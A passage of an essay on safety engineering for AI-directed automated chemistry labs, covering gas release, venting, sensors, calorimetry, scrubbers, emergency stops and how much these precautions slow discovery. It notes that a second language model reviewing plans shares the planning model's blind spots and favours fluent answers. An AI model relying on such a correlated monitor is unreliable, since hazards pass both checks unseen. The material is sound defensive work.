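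Adding more checks of the same kind soon stops helping. Suppose three checks trained on the same records each miss 20% of hazards. If their misses were independent, all three would miss only 0.8%. But if 5% of the hazards involve chemistry absent from those records, all three would miss those, and the combined miss rate would be about 5.4%. Adding more checks trained on the same records could not bring it below 5%.

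Checks that use different sources of information are more likely to miss different hazards. Mixing charts draw on accident reports, most predictors on patents, and quantum chemistry on calculated energies. All of them can still miss the same hazard, as they probably would have with DIC and Oxyma before anyone suspected that pair. A laboratory should therefore test its checks on the same set of known hazards and count how many hazards every check misses, instead of multiplying the checks' separate miss rates.

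Having a second language model review the plan may add less protection than expected. In *ChemCrow*, a GPT-4 evaluator preferred plain GPT-4's answers, while expert chemists preferred ChemCrow's and found that plain GPT-4 often got facts wrong. The evaluator favoured answers that were fluent and looked complete. Current models are much stronger, but a reviewer with the same training as the planning model is still likely to make some of the same mistakes.

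*Safe-SDL* argues that a single failure must get through several independent layers of protection before it can cause physical harm. For an unexpected gas, some of those layers are not independent, because the simulation and the test of its results both depend on the same model of the reaction. If that model leaves out the gas, the predicted pressure stays low and the plan passes both. A pressure sensor on the vial responds to the gas whether or not anyone predicted it.

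### Limiting the amount of gas

The simplest physical protection is to make the first run very small. Suppose a vial with 0.1 mL of headspace contains 0.001 mmol of the main reactant. Even if each molecule of reactant released three molecules of gas, the pressure would rise by only about 0.7 atm. If 96 such vials each released 0.001 mmol of hydrogen cyanide into a 1 cubic metre enclosure, the concentration would reach about 2.4 ppm, roughly half the European short-term exposure limit.

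This protection has gaps. Reagents are often present in larger amounts than the main reactant, and a solvent that decomposes could release far more gas than either. Some products are dangerous even in trace amounts. If the same vial produced 0.001 mmol of bis(chloromethyl) ether vapour, the concentration in the enclosure would be about 24 times the exposure limit. A reaction can also seem safe in a small vial but run away in a flask.

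### Venting the gas or containing it

A vented vial has an opening, such as a needle through the septum, connected to a tube that carries gas to an exhaust. A one-way valve can keep air from flowing back in. Venting prevents pressure buildup even if nobody expected a gas. However, foam or solid can block a narrow needle, and a sudden burst of gas may be released too fast to escape through it. Solvent can also evaporate through the vent, which changes the concentration and can spoil the experiment.

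A pressure-rated vessel keeps the gas inside, so it suits reactions that must stay closed. Before anyone opens it, the vessel should cool and then release its pressure slowly into an exhaust. For larger vessels, *Safe-SDL* recommends relief valves and rupture disks, which open or burst when the pressure reaches a set limit. Both work without software or power. But engineers have to size them for the worst release they consider credible, and an unforeseen runaway reaction could produce gas faster than the opening can release it.

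### Measuring what the reaction gives off

A pressure sensor can reveal a gas that liquid analysis would miss. Rearranging the gas law gives the amount:

n = pV/(RT)

In a 1 mL headspace, a pressure rise of 10 millibar corresponds to about 0.0004 mmol of gas. Warming the air in the vial by 3 °C causes the same rise, so the laboratory needs to record the temperature and compare the result with a vial containing only solvent. Leaks and dissolved gas can make the reading too low.

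In a vented vessel, a flow meter measures how fast the gas comes off, which helps chemists choose a safe rate of addition and a large enough vent. Many flow meters determine the flow from how the gas carries heat, so their readings are accurate only when the gas is known.

Neither instrument identifies the gas. A mass spectrometer can help, but simple ones cannot easily distinguish carbon monoxide from nitrogen, because both molecules have a mass of about 28 units. *Safe-SDL* describes a similar failure in an AI-directed synthesis. An unexpected ring-shaped byproduct had the same mass as the intended product, so the system treated the step as a success and carried on. The remedy was to add NMR, which could distinguish the two compounds. Infrared light can distinguish carbon monoxide from nitrogen, because only carbon monoxide absorbs it.

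The table shows why a laboratory needs more than one kind of instrument:

| Gas | Raises pressure or flow | Absorbs infrared light | Removed by a basic scrubber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | Yes | No | No |
| Carbon monoxide | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nitrogen | Yes | No | No |
| Carbon dioxide | Yes, though some dissolves | Yes | Yes |
| Hydrogen cyanide | Partly, since much can dissolve | Yes | Yes |
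| Hydrazoic acid | Partly, since much can dissolve | Yes | Yes |

A reaction calorimeter measures heat. One common type compares the temperature of the mixture with that of a fluid flowing around the vessel:

heat flow = UA(T_mixture − T_fluid)

Here A is the area of the wall between them and U describes how easily heat passes through it. Chemists can add up the heat flow over time to get the total heat released, then estimate how hot the mixture would get if cooling failed. Another type, the adiabatic calorimeter, lets almost no heat escape and records temperature and pressure as the reaction speeds up. Its conditions are closer to those in a large flask.

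Calorimetry can miss a gas that forms with little heat. The heat of a peptide coupling, for example, would probably hide the small side reaction between DIC and Oxyma. Each measurement can also take hours, so calorimetry makes sense before scaling up a reaction, but not for every vial on a plate.

### Scrubbers, detectors and automatic shutdown

A scrubber passes exhaust gas through a liquid that dissolves it or reacts with it. A basic solution captures acidic gases such as hydrogen chloride and hydrogen cyanide, but carbon monoxide and hydrogen pass through and need a safe exhaust. The liquid eventually runs out of capacity, and adding acid to the waste later can release captured cyanide as gas. For unfamiliar reactions, a scrubber is best used in addition to good ventilation.

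Gas detectors warn about gas that has already escaped. Many toxic-gas detectors contain an electrochemical cell, in which the gas reacts at an electrode and produces a current. The laboratory has to choose a cell for each gas, so this protection depends on someone having anticipated that gas. The cells can also respond to other gases. Many carbon monoxide cells react to hydrogen, for example, and that false reading could be a useful warning in a laboratory with no hydrogen detector. Detecting a nitrogen release requires an oxygen sensor, which sounds an alarm when the oxygen level in the air falls too low.

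Detectors are most useful when they trigger an automatic response. The system should stop adding reagents, turn off the heating, increase the ventilation and keep the enclosure locked until the gas has cleared. It usually should not cut all the power, because that would stop the fans and cooling. Stirring often needs to continue to keep solids from settling.

The emergency stop in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* blocks new submissions until a person releases it, and the researchers did not need to use it during the experiment. Blocking new requests may be enough for the measurements in that study, but it would not stop chemicals that are already mixed from reacting. Zhang and colleagues propose marking irreversible operations in advance, so that the software can require stricter approval for them and prohibit automatic retries. Mixing two reagents would be a good operation to mark.

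They also point out that an accident-free record means little unless the system has been seriously tested, and recommend deliberately introducing faults under controlled conditions. A laboratory could release a little carbon dioxide into a test vial and check that the pressure sensor responds. It could also test each toxic-gas detector with a certified calibration gas and time the shutdown.

### Would these precautions slow discovery too much?

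An agent searching for new chemistry will propose many unfamiliar reactions. If the laboratory treats them all as possible sources of gas, most of the precautions will turn out to be unnecessary. Vents can ruin air-sensitive reactions and cannot be used when a gas is a reactant. Chemists might also start to ignore the rule if they keep having to review harmless plans because of it.

A small vented trial adds little work and takes far less time than a chemist's review. Running 8 trial vials before a plate of 384 would add about 2% to the number of experiments. The trials could also show early that a plan does not work. Even a few trials would probably have included the two incompatible ingredients that spoiled the first round of the Google and Molecule.one project.

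Testing a sample of the plate gives much weaker protection against a rare combination. If 1% of the combinations release gas, eight randomly chosen vials have only about an 8% chance of including one. It would therefore be safer to use vented vials for the whole plate where the chemistry allows it, and to save the trials for ingredients that many vials share. Reactions that cannot be vented could go into pressure-rated vials at the smallest practical scale.

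The laboratory could relax these limits as it collects measurements. *Safe-SDL* suggests giving a system more autonomy only after it has completed hundreds of operations without an incident. Such a record is weak evidence about other kinds of reaction, so an agent would have to start again with small vented trials when it moved to a new reaction class.

The objection is stronger when a reaction moves to the bench, because calorimetry and gas measurement could take a day or more for each reaction, and the agent may have found dozens that work. But chemists normally repeat only a few of them at larger scale, where an unexpected gas would do more harm, so spending a day measuring each one is reasonable.
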